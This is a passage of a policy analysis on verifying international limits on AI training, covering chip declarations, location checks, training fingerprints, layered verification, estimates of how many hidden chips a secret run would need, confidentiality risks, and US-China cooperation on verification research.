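1. Each country declares its advanced AI chips, with their serial numbers, owners and locations.
2. Inspectors count the chips on site and compare the list with sales records and the output of chip factories.
3. They confirm what a random sample of the chips has been computing.
4. They look for chips and data centres that are missing from the list.

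Location checks could help with the count. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question, and the chip uses a secret key stored inside it to answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip had not moved from Texas to Shanghai, but not which building it was in.

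For the third step, Shavit suggested that built-in software on each chip occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model in its memory. The developer keeps a log of the training run, including the data, settings and copies of the model saved along the way. An inspector reruns a short stretch of training to see whether it leads from one saved copy to the next, then checks that the fingerprints match the log. A developer that had secretly trained a banned model would have to invent a false history that produced the same fingerprints, which should be very difficult.

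Inspectors would need to examine only a small share of the chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and uses 8,000 of them for a banned run. A random sample of 375 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 8,000. This assumes that the fingerprints are reliable and that the developer can't guess which chips the inspectors will choose.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) at RAND and other institutions describe more ways to gather evidence, in six largely independent layers. One is security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, such as taps on the network cables and sensors that measure power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work.

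Several weak verification layers can add up to a strong system. If each of the six layers had a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, together they would catch 95 percent of violations. The three that rely on people would catch 78 percent alone. These numbers are invented, and the layers may not fail independently, since a government that frightened its engineers into silence could defeat all three human layers at once.

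### How many hidden chips would be enough?

The answer depends mainly on how large a training run the agreement forbids. Take 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft export controls, and assume that the cheating country:

- uses chips like Nvidia's H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training
- gets 40 percent of that speed in practice
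- runs the chips without interruption for 365 days, or about 31.5 million seconds
- has them well connected to each other
- uses current training methods and needs no extra computing power for experiments

Each chip then performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations in the year. Dividing 10²⁶ by that figure gives roughly 8,000 chips.

| Size of the secret run | Hidden H100s needed for one year |
|---|---|
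| 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft | 80 |
| 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft | 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 80,000 |

The 8,000 chips would become 16,000 if experiments took as much computing power as the final run, or about 2,700 if better methods made training three times as efficient. A country could finish in three months with four times as many chips.

The 8,000 chips needed for the run would be relatively easy to hide. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server and cooling, they would use about 11 megawatts, which could pass for the power use of a large factory. Eight thousand is also only 6 percent of the middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024. Even if inspectors tracked 98.5 percent of a stock of one million chips, the 15,000 they missed would be almost twice as many as the run required.

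Chinese-made chips are even harder to count from outside. Feith's low and high estimates of Huawei's 2026 output differ by the equivalent of 98,000 Nvidia B300s, or about 330,000 H100s, which is 40 times the number in the example. Inspectors would need access to the records of Huawei and its suppliers before they could trust a Chinese declaration.

Whether a secret run of this size would matter depends on the agreement. A project with 8,000 chips would probably fall behind the legal project if both countries kept developing AI slowly under supervision, but it could take the lead if everyone else had stopped. A supervised slowdown can therefore tolerate more hidden chips than a complete halt.

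### What works now, and what would take years?

Governments can already use satellite images, electricity records, sales data and informants to find very large data centres. Companies can let outsiders watch their training. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to employees'. Such evaluators could help enforce American rules, but Beijing would have little reason to trust those chosen by an American company unless it had some say in the choice.

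The tools for confirming what chips compute are much less mature. Baker and colleagues concluded that many of them had not been built or had not been tested against a determined attacker. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, the necessary technology would take one or two years to develop. Installing it would take longer, because millions of chips already in use lack the right security features and would need extra devices. The plan also assumes that governments have about ten years before computing power becomes too hard to track.

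Inspectors would also have trouble telling permitted work from forbidden work. Serving customers used to look different from training, which requires constant communication between many chips. But in reinforcement learning, a model must also produce huge numbers of answers, so much of that training looks like serving customers. Inspectors would struggle to enforce an 80–20 split between customers and research from network traffic alone.

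A speed limit on self-improvement would be the hardest to check, because nobody outside a data centre can measure how fast an AI system is improving its successor. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei compares his speed limit to the later American-Soviet limits on missiles, which satellites could count.

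McGuire says any agreement to constrain AI would be "impossible to verify". He is probably right that a strict worldwide pause could not be verified with the tools of 2026. But he is too pessimistic about a future limit on the largest training runs, which need so many chips and so much electricity that they would leave several kinds of evidence. His own strategy also depends on some verification, since he expects China to comply for fear that superior American AI would detect cheating.

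ChinAI warns that tighter export controls could undermine cooperation on chip-based verification. If Chinese developers switch to domestic chips, American companies will not have sales records for those chips or be able to build security features into them. The United States could then have a larger lead but be less able to check an agreement.

### What would inspection expose?

An inspector who could copy a model's weights would gain the product of years of work. Training logs would show a developer's data and methods, and network traffic could include customers' private information. American companies have more to lose because their models are more advanced. Both countries' armed forces would also want to keep military work hidden from foreign inspectors.

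Shavit's design reduces the risk by giving inspectors fingerprints of the models instead of the models themselves. To rerun part of the training, inspectors could use a computer that both countries had examined and that reported only whether the result matched. Developers would still have to trust that the computer had no hidden way to leak their secrets.

Even a simple list of chips would be sensitive. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include smuggled chips, so their owners would want protection from American prosecution. The list would also reveal the locations of each side's most important data centres, which would be very useful to a government planning for sabotage. Countries that had adopted a policy of deterrence by sabotage might therefore refuse to declare their sites.

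### Which safety research can rivals share?

Some of the missing tools could come from joint research. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025) considered how such research might speed up dangerous abilities, help one side much more than the other, leak sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

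A protocol might set out how to report an incident, what to record during a safety test, or when an agent must ask a person for permission. Two companies can follow the same procedure without showing each other their models. Detailed tests for dangerous abilities are riskier to share because of what they can reveal.

Verification is particularly suitable for cooperation between the United States and China because neither country gains much from a system that only it trusts. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a precedent from the Cold War, when American and Soviet experts worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data. In 1988 they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods.

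Chinese and American engineers could try something similar with a few hundred older chips in a third country. One team would try to train a forbidden model secretly while the other tried to detect it, and then they would swap roles. Using hardware built for the experiment would avoid revealing flaws in the chips that either country relies on. The exercise would cost very little compared with a frontier training run, and it could begin before the governments had agreed on any limit.
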